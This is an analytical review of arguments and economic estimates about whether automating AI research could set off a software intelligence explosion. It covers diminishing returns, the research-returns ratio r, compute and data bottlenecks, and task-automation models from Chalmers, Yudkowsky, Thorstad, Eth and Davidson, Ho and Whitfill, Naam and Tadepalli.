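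Felten had already considered the objection in *Singularity Skepticism 3*. He granted that the two scales are mathematically equivalent but thought Elo more natural, because chess officials adopted it long before anyone was arguing about AI, and the United States Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. These are reasonable grounds for classifying chess players by Elo, but they have little bearing on how much a smarter machine would speed up AI research. Nobody knows whether an extra 200 points of skill at machine design would add a fixed amount to the pace of progress or multiply it.

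How fast growth appears in Felten's equation depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If *I* is like an Elo rating, it can be converted to a strength, *S* = *e*<sup>*I*</sup>. The percentage growth rate of *S* is then ln *I*, which rises without limit as *I* grows, so the process Felten described as barely faster than linear is super-exponential in strength. Growth still doesn't reach infinity in finite time on either scale.

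The change of scale doesn't remove the diminishing returns, however. Felten estimated that computing power grew 60% a year. If algorithms improved equally fast, a chess program's effective computing power grew by a factor of about 2.6 a year, while its odds of winning rose by a factor of 1.33. On these rough figures, a program needed about ten times the effective computing power to double its odds. Ord refutes the claim that progress in chess was merely linear, but he doesn't resolve Felten's doubt about how much a given increase in inputs can improve performance.

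Felten added that chess has a ceiling on either scale. He cited research by Ken Regan that put perfect play at a rating of about 3600. The best programs were then rated around 3400 to 3500. In *Singularity Skepticism 4*, he described a similar limit on the value of accuracy. If an AI system's error rate falls exponentially, and people start using the system once it makes fewer mistakes than they do, the benefit rises sharply at that moment and soon levels off because few errors remain to be removed. Long, steady technical progress would then look like a single sudden step to outsiders.

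### From acceleration to plateau

A ceiling on capability changes an explosive curve only near the end. In the *p* = 2 example, let the growth rate be *A*²(1 − *A*/*K*), where *K* is the highest capability possible. If *K* is a million, the ceiling lowers the growth rate by only 0.1% when capability is 1,000, and by half when it is 500,000. Capability in the model would reach 99% of the ceiling about nine minutes after the one-year mark. No real research process could do this, because its last steps would have to take seconds or less. A minimum generation time would slow the growth long before the ceiling mattered.

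Ord lists several possible limits on an intelligence explosion. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of the chip. Training data may lack the information needed for some skills. The process could also stall earlier, because of some weakness in the AI that began it or because the growing system becomes too complex to improve. An intelligence explosion might therefore end well below the highest possible intelligence, and explosions from different starting systems might end at different levels.

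He combines the two kinds of limit in a trajectory he finds quite plausible. It assumes that each pass through the loop improves capability by a fixed percentage until capability nears the ceiling.

| Phase | What happens | Growth in capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do all the research | Exponential, at human speed |
| 1 | AI does more and more of the work, and generation time falls | Super-exponential |
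| 2 | Research is fully automatic, and generation time has reached its floor | Exponential, at machine speed |
| 3 | Capability approaches its ceiling | Slows to a plateau |

Models that predict an infinity could describe phase 1 well, but they would fail once the generation time stopped falling. In the example with a floor of one month, phase 1 lasts 46.5 months and raises capability 32-fold. The monthly doublings of phase 2 can then continue for about five months if the ceiling is about a thousand times the starting capability, or about fifteen months if it is a million times.

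## Diminishing returns: whether each improvement makes the next one easier

AI research can speed itself up only if better AI systems find improvements faster than improvements become harder to find. Good treated it as obvious that they would. Since 2010, other writers have tried to state this premise exactly, refute it or measure whether it holds.

### Chalmers's argument from AI to AI++

In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers set out the case for an intelligence explosion as a philosophical argument. He defined AI as a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and AI+ as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

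1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.
4. So there will be AI++.

Chalmers qualified each line with the words "absent defeaters", which covers obstacles such as a war, a disaster or a decision to stop.

The step from AI to AI+ works if people build the first AI with what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that they can improve to get more intelligent results. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because parents who get better at it don't have more intelligent children. Training a program on larger computers with better algorithms seems to be extendible.

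The step from AI+ to AI++ repeats Good's argument, with each machine designing a better one. Chalmers saw that the gains might shrink, so he relied on a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes a later version, in which an increase of δ in a system's intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

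If gains fall even slightly short of proportional, the result is very different. If every generation designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence increases a thousandfold in 73 generations. But if each percentage gain is only nine-tenths as large as the one before (10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on), intelligence never exceeds about 2.65 times its starting level.

Chalmers considered diminishing returns the most promising objection to his argument, but he expected returns to increase instead. A machine 10% more intelligent might make breakthroughs that lead to a further gain of much more than 10%. He gave the example of Alan Turing, who was only slightly better at design than an average person on the scale of possible minds, but could design a computer when the average person could design nothing of importance. The example probably exaggerates the effect, because several other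 people were developing computers at about the same time, and all of them relied on earlier mathematics and electronics.

The thesis also seems to require a numerical scale of intelligence. Chalmers tried to avoid this requirement by arguing that any self-amplifying ability would be enough, as long as other abilities people care about increase with it. Skill at AI research is the obvious candidate. Using it makes the argument easier to test, because researchers can measure progress in AI software without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

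### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky turned the proportionality thesis into a question about investment. An AI can use its intelligence to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which let it do more thinking. He called the gains "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and asked whether they are large enough to sustain growth.

He began with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started up in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 neutrons in the next round, a number physicists call *k*. The reaction grew because *k* was above 1, but it took two minutes to double, since its growth depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that are released late, when the products of earlier fissions break down. Without these neutrons, *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the neutrons released immediately had given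 a *k* of 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a chain reaction therefore depends on how soon the returns arrive as well as how large they are.

Yudkowsky used *k* as a metaphor for three views of AI. On the most sceptical view, *k* is well below 1, because many problems in computer science need exponentially more computation for each equal step in performance. If *w* units of work yield only log *w* units of improvement, an AI gains almost nothing by reinvesting. With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work yield 6.908 units of improvement. If the AI adds these to the original 1,000 and starts again, it gets 6.915, and further rounds change the result by less than a thousandth. On this view, a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one copy.

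If *k* is just above 1, AI produces steady exponential growth. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, although it contains billions of intelligent people who reinvest what they discover. Machines would at first do a small part of the work, and growth would speed up gradually. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who still expected the economy's doubling time to fall eventually to between a month and a year.

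Yudkowsky favours a *k* well above 1. His main reason is that people can reinvest their discoveries but can't upgrade their brains (weak self-improvement), whereas an AI could upgrade its equivalent of a brain (strong self-improvement). He also argues that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so cognitive gains did not become exponentially harder. He calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified". At best, it suggests that gains do not become much harder just below human intelligence, which is weak evidence about whether they do above it.

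Unlike the reactor, which cannot remove a rod that absorbs its neutrons, an AI that runs out of one kind of improvement can look for another. Estimates based on a single kind of improvement, such as better training algorithms, may therefore understate the returns to research as a whole.

### Thorstad: ideas become harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2022) doubts that any such search would succeed for long enough. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he rejects the claim that self-improvement would then take them several orders of magnitude beyond it at an accelerating rate.

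That claim requires a lot of growth. If intelligence rose by 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. Even if it doubled every two years, the increase would take 20 years. Defenders of the hypothesis usually assume faster growth. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad replies that rapid growth often levels off, so evidence that AI could improve quickly for a while doesn't show that it could keep doing so long enough. He thinks people should give the hypothesis very little credence until its defenders produce many excellent reasons to expect sustained growth.

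His main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish to catch go first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%. In the chip industry, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept Moore's law going only by devoting far more labour and money to it.

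Artificial researchers would also face diminishing returns, because easy discoveries become scarcer no matter who is looking for them. Research gets harder for humans partly because they have to master a growing body of existing knowledge, and Thorstad concedes that AI is better at this. But he expects the remaining decline in research productivity to compound over many rounds of self-improvement until it seriously slows growth.

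The best reply uses his own example, Moore's law. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Over that period, the research effort needed to maintain the pace increased eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of the transistor count. If chips had done the research, and twice as many transistors had meant twice as much research, the effort available would have grown much faster than the effort required. Moore's law thus shows both that ideas get harder to find and that the difficulty can grow too slowly to stop a feedback loop.

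This reply doesn't justify predicting a thousandfold increase in general intelligence, and Thorstad's demand for strong evidence for such a prediction seems fair. Chan and colleagues define an explosion as years of advances in months or less, which requires much less growth. But a loop strong enough to begin an explosion may weaken before it produces superintelligence.

### Chollet: intelligence depends on its environment

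François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made a different objection in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment, an upbringing and a culture as well as a brain. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and a child who grows up without human contact doesn't become an ordinary adult.

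Chollet argued that most of what people call human intelligence lies outside individual brains, in language, books, tools and institutions. People with exceptionally high IQs usually don't make great discoveries, because their circumstances limit what they can do. An AI that improved only its own "brain" would soon meet the same limits. Chollet added that civilisation already improves itself recursively, yet science has advanced at a roughly steady pace even as the number of scientists has grown exponentially.

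But the environment can't be the whole explanation. A chimpanzee raised among people doesn't learn calculus, so what an animal can learn from its surroundings also depends on its brain. Modern AI systems start with much of the culture that Chollet had in mind, because developers train them on a large part of what people have written. A company that runs many copies of a system can also give them tools, shared records and separate roles, so that the whole community improves instead of one isolated mind.

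AI research also suits AI agents unusually well because, as Chan and colleagues note, an agent can change some code, run it and soon see whether the change helped. In biology it might have to wait for slow and expensive experiments. Chollet's objection is therefore weaker against a loop confined to AI software than against the claim that the resulting system would quickly master everything else. His observation about science is a version of the problem of diminishing returns, which economists have tried to quantify.

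### The economic model: λ, β and *r*

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses a toy model to explain the conflict between a growing workforce and growing difficulty. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

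What happens next depends on how many papers the later doublings take.

| Doubling of efficiency | Researchers | Papers needed if progress fizzles | Time taken | Papers needed if progress explodes | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

Progress can accelerate even if each improvement is harder to find than the last. If each doubling takes more than twice as many papers as the one before, the workforce can't keep up and progress slows. If it takes more papers than the one before but fewer than twice as many, progress accelerates, and in this example the model reaches infinity after eight months.

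The toy model assumes that twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. Jones's equation relaxes this assumption by raising research labour to the power *λ*, and uses *β* to measure how quickly new ideas get harder to find. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, describes similar effects without equations. It argues that adding agents and computing power increases repetition, which corresponds to a low *λ*. It also cites the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next more difficult, which corresponds to a high *β*.

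Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling software efficiency, *A*, doubles research labour. The percentage growth rate of *A* is then proportional to

*A*<sup>*λ* − *β*</sup>

Growth accelerates if *λ* is larger than *β*, or equivalently if *r* = *λ*/*β* is larger than 1. The ratio *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

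If *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.4, each doubling of efficiency enlarges the workforce, which raises the growth rate by 52%, since 2<sup>0.6</sup> is about 1.52. It also makes ideas harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by 24%, since 2<sup>−0.4</sup> is about 0.76. The net effect is a rise of about 15% per doubling. After ten doublings, the growth rate is 2<sup>10 × 0.2</sup> = 4 times as high.

With a higher *β* of 0.75, the workforce grows as before, but the difficulty lowers the growth rate by 41% at each doubling, which more than cancels the gain from the larger workforce. After ten doublings, the growth rate is 2<sup>−1.5</sup>, or about 0.35, times its initial value.

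| | *λ* = 0.6, *β* = 0.4 | *λ* = 0.6, *β* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = *λ*/*β* | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Growth rate after one doubling | 1.15 times as high | 0.90 times as high |
| Growth rate after ten doublings | 4 times as high | 0.35 times as high |
| Length of the tenth doubling, if the first takes 6 months | 1.7 months | 15.3 months |
| Time for all ten doublings | 35 months | 100 months |

Even in the slowing case, software becomes 1,024 times as efficient in a little over eight years. Eth and Davidson give a similar example with a faster start. If full automation cuts the first doubling time to one month and *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but efficiency still grows about thirtyfold in the first ten months. When *r* is below 1, progress does not accelerate after full automation, but it can still be fast for a while.

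The ratio *r* determines whether growth accelerates, but the pace of acceleration depends on the difference between *λ* and *β*. With *λ* = 0.3 and *β* = 0.2, *r* is again 1.5, yet the growth rate only doubles over ten doublings of efficiency instead of quadrupling.

The letter *r* also has more than one meaning in this literature. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it for the exponent 1 + *λ* − *β*, which is 1.2 in the accelerating example and 0.85 in the slowing one. Both versions of *r* exceed 1 exactly when *λ* exceeds *β*, so they share a threshold of 1, but their values generally differ. They are easy to confuse because they are equal when *β* is 1.

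### How researchers have estimated *r*

In principle, one can measure *r* before AI research is automated, because human researchers already improve AI software. *r* is the number of times the software's efficiency has doubled divided by the number of times cumulative research effort has doubled. If software improves by 28% a year while research effort grows by 7%, *r* is about 4. Eth and Davidson derive this figure for algorithms in general, using the growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees as a rough guide to effort. They advise treating it with great caution.

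They also report estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation, for several narrower fields.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Learning from less data in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

The figure for computer vision is more relevant to modern AI than most of the others, but its 90% range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. It also measures only how much less computation it takes to train a system. An AI company could use that saving to train more capable systems, but it could run more automated researchers only if the systems also took less computation to run.

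Eth and Davidson think these figures leave out important gains. Better instructions, tools and fine-tuning multiply the benefits of better training, and counting them might double *r*. Counting entirely new abilities might double it again. This gives a best guess of 1 to 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had growing computing power for their experiments, and researchers with a fixed stock of chips would not. The final range is consistent with either a fizzle or an explosion, and the adjustments rest largely on judgement.

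In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) made new estimates of *r* for Epoch AI, covering computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field and combined this with existing estimates of how fast software efficiency had grown. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, so its lower end is just above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values well below it.

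Ho and Whitfill acknowledge two weaknesses in their data. A count of papers on language misses ideas from other fields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses residual connections, which came largely from work on computer vision. They also had only an average growth rate for software progress, not yearly figures, so they had to assume progress was steady.

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried another measure, based on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. The company's research computing grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year, its staff at 0.85 and the efficiency of language-model training at 1.1. From OpenAI's budget, they estimated that computing accounts for about two-thirds of research input, which means that combined input grew at about 1.15 a year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency (1.1) by that of input (1.15) gives an *r* of about 0.96, just below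 the threshold of 1. This measure avoids counting papers but leaves out the academic research that OpenAI also uses. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including it would raise the estimate.

The two-thirds figure matters even more if the stock of chips stops growing. In one standard model of production, a larger workforce can then make up for only part of the missing computing power. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this divides *r* by three, lowering the estimates from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between about 0.4 and 0.6. Whether research depends on computing power in this way therefore matters at least as much as the estimates themselves.

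The estimates have other biases. Chan and colleagues note that some software advances, including the Transformer, help much more on large training runs than on small ones. Researchers may therefore have credited software with progress that was possible only because computing power was growing, which would make *r* too high. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after the main stage of training. They also model progress as adding more researchers of equal ability, although a single genius might solve problems that any number of mediocre researchers could not.

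### From *r* to a tenfold increase in pace

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's results to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation, leaving out limits on computing power and data. The calculation has four steps:

1. Averaged over the three fields, *λ* is 1.40 and *β* is 1.01, a difference of 0.39.
2. Each doubling of software efficiency raises the growth rate by a factor of 2<sup>0.39</sup>, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last.
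3. A tenfold increase in the growth rate takes log<sub>2</sub>(10)/0.39 doublings, or about 8.5.
4. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for the efficiency of training, the whole series takes about 17 months.

After roughly a year and a half, AI would make as much progress in about five weeks as it now makes in a year. This requires *r* to stay at its present level while software becomes about 360 times as efficient. The calculation may also overestimate the first doubling time, which it takes from a period when people still did much of the research. If automation had already reduced that time to one month, as Eth and Davidson suppose, the same acceleration would take less than four months.

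The value of *λ* is a more serious problem. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, as if they never duplicated one another's work and each newcomer made the others more productive. In Jones's original model, *λ* can't exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic and explain that their data can't determine *λ* and *β* separately. They hoped that the ratio, *r*, would be more reliable, but the 17-month figure depends on the difference between *λ* and *β*, which is the part of the estimate they trusted least.

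The same evidence for acceleration is also compatible with much slower acceleration. If *r* stays the same but *λ* is reduced to 0.6, *β* is about 0.43 and the difference between *λ* and *β* is only 0.17. Each doubling then takes 89% as long as the last. A tenfold increase in pace takes about 20 doublings, or roughly three years, and requires *r* to stay constant while software becomes about a million times as efficient.

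### Why Naam finds the loop too weak

In September 2026, Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, published a much more sceptical estimate on the economist Noah Smith's blog. He concluded that the self-improvement loop in AI would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. If the threshold is a strength of 1, his estimate puts the present loop between 0.1 and 0.2. At that strength, an initial improvement of 10% would lead to a total improvement of only 11% to 12.5%.

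Naam expects AI to keep improving very quickly by the standards of other technologies and eventually to conduct research autonomously. He doubts that this would lead to runaway growth without a major conceptual breakthrough. In October, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he called his estimate tentative and said new data might change it.

Naam's findings differ from the estimates of *r* partly because they cover an earlier stage of automation. Naam's evidence comes from AI companies now, while people still direct the research. At OpenAI, tokens per researcher grew 124-fold, but experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. If the relationship were a simple power law, doubling the use of AI would lead to about 7% more experiments. Eth and Davidson's model, like Chan and colleagues' calculation, starts only after AI has taken over every research task, when people can no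 longer slow it down.

Tokens are also a poor measure of research labour. Researchers may use extra tokens for minor chores, or to improve each experiment instead of running more. But Naam thinks even fully autonomous AI researchers would face diminishing returns at every step.

The estimates also differ over how much extra researchers contribute. Naam objects to the assumption that doubling research labour makes software progress 2.6 times as fast, and to the toy model in which doubling labour doubles the number of papers. He argues that experiments with teams of AI agents show much smaller gains on hard problems. If output grew with the 0.5 power of the number of agents, doubling it would take four times as many agents. With a power of 0.2 it would take 32 times as many, and with 0.1, 1,024 times. Naam thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams points to logarithmic gains or worse.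 With logarithmic gains, multiplying the number of agents by ten always adds the same amount to output, which is too little to keep up if each doubling of efficiency requires a fixed percentage more research than the last.

The most striking counterexample is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in an 88-hour run with about 10,000 agents. Naam replies that one can't tell from the number of agents how much the last few thousand contributed. That is true, but his own evidence is mainly about how many agents it helps to put on a single hard problem. AI research also includes many separate problems, and he accepts that more agents can get through independent work faster. It is unclear how much of AI research is independent in this way.

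The two sides also measure different kinds of progress. Most estimates of *r* measure the fall in computation needed for a given result, whereas Naam asks whether AI can solve harder problems. Software could become twice as efficient every few months while each doubling added only a little to what the best system can do. Similarly, chess programs needed about ten times the effective computing power to double their odds of winning.

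*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), an essay by Smith, summarises a model by two other economists, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. By itself, this shows only that *β* is above zero, which Eth and Davidson also assume. Diminishing returns prevent acceleration only if *β* is larger than *λ*.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate the strength of each feedback loop by multiplying the strengths of its links. Suppose a 10% improvement in AI raises research output by 5%, and this extra research improves AI by 4%. The links have strengths of 0.5 and 0.8, so the loop has a strength of 0.4 and the improvement fades. Using existing data, they find that the real loops are not yet strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself, though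 the loops appear to be getting stronger. Chan and colleagues also accept that current productivity gains fall short of the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

The two sides thus agree more about the present than they appear to from the headline numbers. They disagree about what full automation would change, and OpenAI's 1.6-fold increase in experiments is consistent with either view. If researchers lacked the time to design and supervise more experiments, automation would remove that limit, but if they lacked computing power, additional AI researchers would have to wait for the same chips.

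## Compute, experiments and tasks that resist automation

A company with unlimited research labour would still need chips for experiments, data for training, people for any work its AI systems couldn't do, and time for training runs to finish. Research labour could plausibly become very abundant. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. If a researcher's day of work takes 500,000 tokens, that is enough for the work of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 to 200 million, while the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would need no more computing power to run than today's systems. Chan and colleagues list the four needs above as possible limits on a software-driven explosion, and find the evidence on them mixed, indirect or missing.

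### Chips for experiments

A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to train a model to find out whether it works. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024, 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), one of the strongest objections to such an explosion is that, beyond some point, progress can't speed up without more chips.

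The objection depends on whether labour can replace chips. Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other, like butter and margarine in a cake. They are complements if it doesn't, like left and right shoes. AI research could work either way. With more labour, a company could choose more carefully which ideas to test, design each test better and try ideas on small models first. But if only a large experiment can show whether an idea works, extra researchers will have to wait for chips.

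Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. The table uses a standard formula that gives chips and labour equal weight, and shows how research output changes as labour grows while the stock of chips stays fixed.

| *σ* | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 times the output | 1 | 1 |
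| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |

If *σ* is below 1, adding labour cannot raise output past a ceiling. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derived the conditions under which the feedback loop accelerates. If *σ* is above 1, it accelerates whenever returns to research effort, *r*, exceed 1. If *σ* is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's weight in research has to exceed 1, which is why Ho and Whitfill divided their estimates by three. If *σ* is below 1, the loop accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances. A fixed team of human researchers would then produce an explosion even without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

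They then tried to estimate *σ* from the choices of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. The method assumes that companies buy the cheapest mix of inputs that meets their needs. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over the period, so the estimate depends on how far the companies shifted toward computing. If the relative price of computing halves, a company with a *σ* of 2 will use four times as much computing per researcher, and a company with a *σ* of 0 will use the same amount.

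The answer depended on how they defined the input. Counting raw computing power gave a *σ* of 2.58, which makes chips and labour strong substitutes. Counting experiments near the size of the largest models gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make the two inputs perfect complements.

Both results come from the same 27 observations, but they differ because raw computing power became cheaper while full-size experiments became more expensive. If computing becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training runs grow a hundredfold, for example, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing over these years. If they were buying raw computing power, they were moving toward the input that had become cheaper, as buyers do with substitutes,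 but if they were buying full-size experiments, they kept paying for something that was becoming more expensive, as buyers do with complements.

The data don't establish which of these readings is correct. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments a company could run, yet the estimate near zero is meant to measure how companies trade that number against labour. The estimate of 2.58 rests on better data but isn't stable. It falls to 1.49 if the sample starts in 2020. With a different measure of computing prices it falls to 0.89, which would make computing and labour complements. Neither estimate should carry much weight in a forecast.

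How far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments matters more. If tests at a thousandth of full size are reliable, the same chips can run a thousand times as many. A one-off gain doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, but AI researchers who kept getting better at extrapolation could keep running more experiments on the same chips. Chan and colleagues note that people can already extrapolate some results from very small scales. They add that more efficient algorithms don't remove the bottleneck by themselves, because the gains apply in the same proportion to experiments and final training runs.

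A fixed supply of chips might also limit how much a new algorithm helps, because some methods are useful only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which capability is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. With *T* fixed at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* further adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

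An experiment could settle much of this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and compare their progress. Companies could spend less by using AI labour for the trial, and less still by asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials of their own. Even a good trial would cover perhaps a doubling or a tenfold increase in labour, but automation could bring a thousandfold increase, where *σ* might be different.

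### Data and automatic checking

Language models learned most of what they know from internet text and from examples that human experts wrote. Chan and colleagues report that internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Experts may also struggle to demonstrate useful solutions to a system that is already better than they are.

In mathematics and programming, companies have found a way around both limits. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks which ones succeed, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. If a model solves a programming task 3% of the time, a hundred attempts yield about three working solutions, and nobody has to write an example. The method needs a reliable check and at least an occasional success.

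AI research meets these requirements better than most fields because agents can quickly test their own changes, but some parts of it are easier to check than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with jobs that are quick to test, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with those that are slow to test, such as designing new architectures. Outside computing, checking a result may mean waiting for a clinical trial or a season's harvest.

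A shortage of data might therefore limit what the loop produces without stopping it. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The loop requires only the narrow ones. AI could become vastly better at optimising code and proving theorems while its skill at running a business or treating patients improved slowly for lack of good feedback. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, though they accept that a narrow system might discover learning methods that work everywhere.

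Researchers disagree about how much past progress came from data. Cunningham and colleagues cite one argument that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, so data won't become a bottleneck, and another, by Beren Millidge, that most algorithmic progress consists of better data. If Millidge is right, some of the gains won't recur, because filtering junk out of a collection of web pages seems to be a one-time improvement. Designing new practice problems for models is easier to continue, and AI systems could take over some of that work.

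Few figures on what companies spend on data are public, and Cunningham and colleagues ask for them. These figures would show whether data are getting scarcer, but a test of transfer would be more decisive. A company could train a model only on problems that a program can check, then measure how much it improves at work that takes experts weeks to judge. Large gains would mean that automatic checking can replace human examples well beyond mathematics and code.

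### Work that only people can do

A few tasks that AI can't do may hold back an otherwise automated process, like the delays in Amdahl's law. Economists call this a Baumol effect. As the automated tasks become cheap and fast, the remaining ones make up a growing share of the total cost, until they determine how fast the whole process can go.

Most of the growth models behind estimates of *r* ignore this problem because they treat research labour as a single quantity. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI instead splits research into many tasks and lets AI improve in two ways. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing does on those tasks. Contrary to ordinary usage, doing an automated task better counts as efficiency.

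AI that can do more kinds of task doesn't help a company that has too few AI workers. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of 9,000 more, and AI can do 90% of research tasks. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for how well tasks substitute for one another, the tasks that only humans can do would limit the company to 366 times as much research as its people could do alone. But it has the labour of only 10,000 researchers, so it gets ten times as much. Automating the last 10% of tasks wouldn't change that, so the company needs AI that does more work per chip.

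In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough, because the slower one sets the pace. Each has its own version of *r*:

1. The efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli puts these at 0.92 and 0.86 a year, which gives 1.07.
2. The capability returns measure how fast the limit set by human-only tasks rises, again compared with research effort. Tadepalli's central estimate is 3.45.

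Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers capability from METR's time horizon. If a model can do all tasks up to a certain length, and longer tasks become rarer in the same way as in METR's test, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. A human-only share of 50% would fall to 20% after one doubling and 8% after two. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and excludes the rest, which came from more computing.

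Both central estimates exceed the threshold of 1, though the one for efficiency only barely does. Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs from their plausible ranges.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of progress are fast enough for an explosion | 49% |
| Only capability is fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency is fast enough | 7% |
| Neither is fast enough | 7% |

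Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the chosen ranges. The finding that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws is firmer. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of more than ten. Three of the four estimates that Tadepalli combined show how much depends on which estimate is used.

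| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Efficiency returns it would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, without hardware gains | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Computation needed to train a language model to a fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
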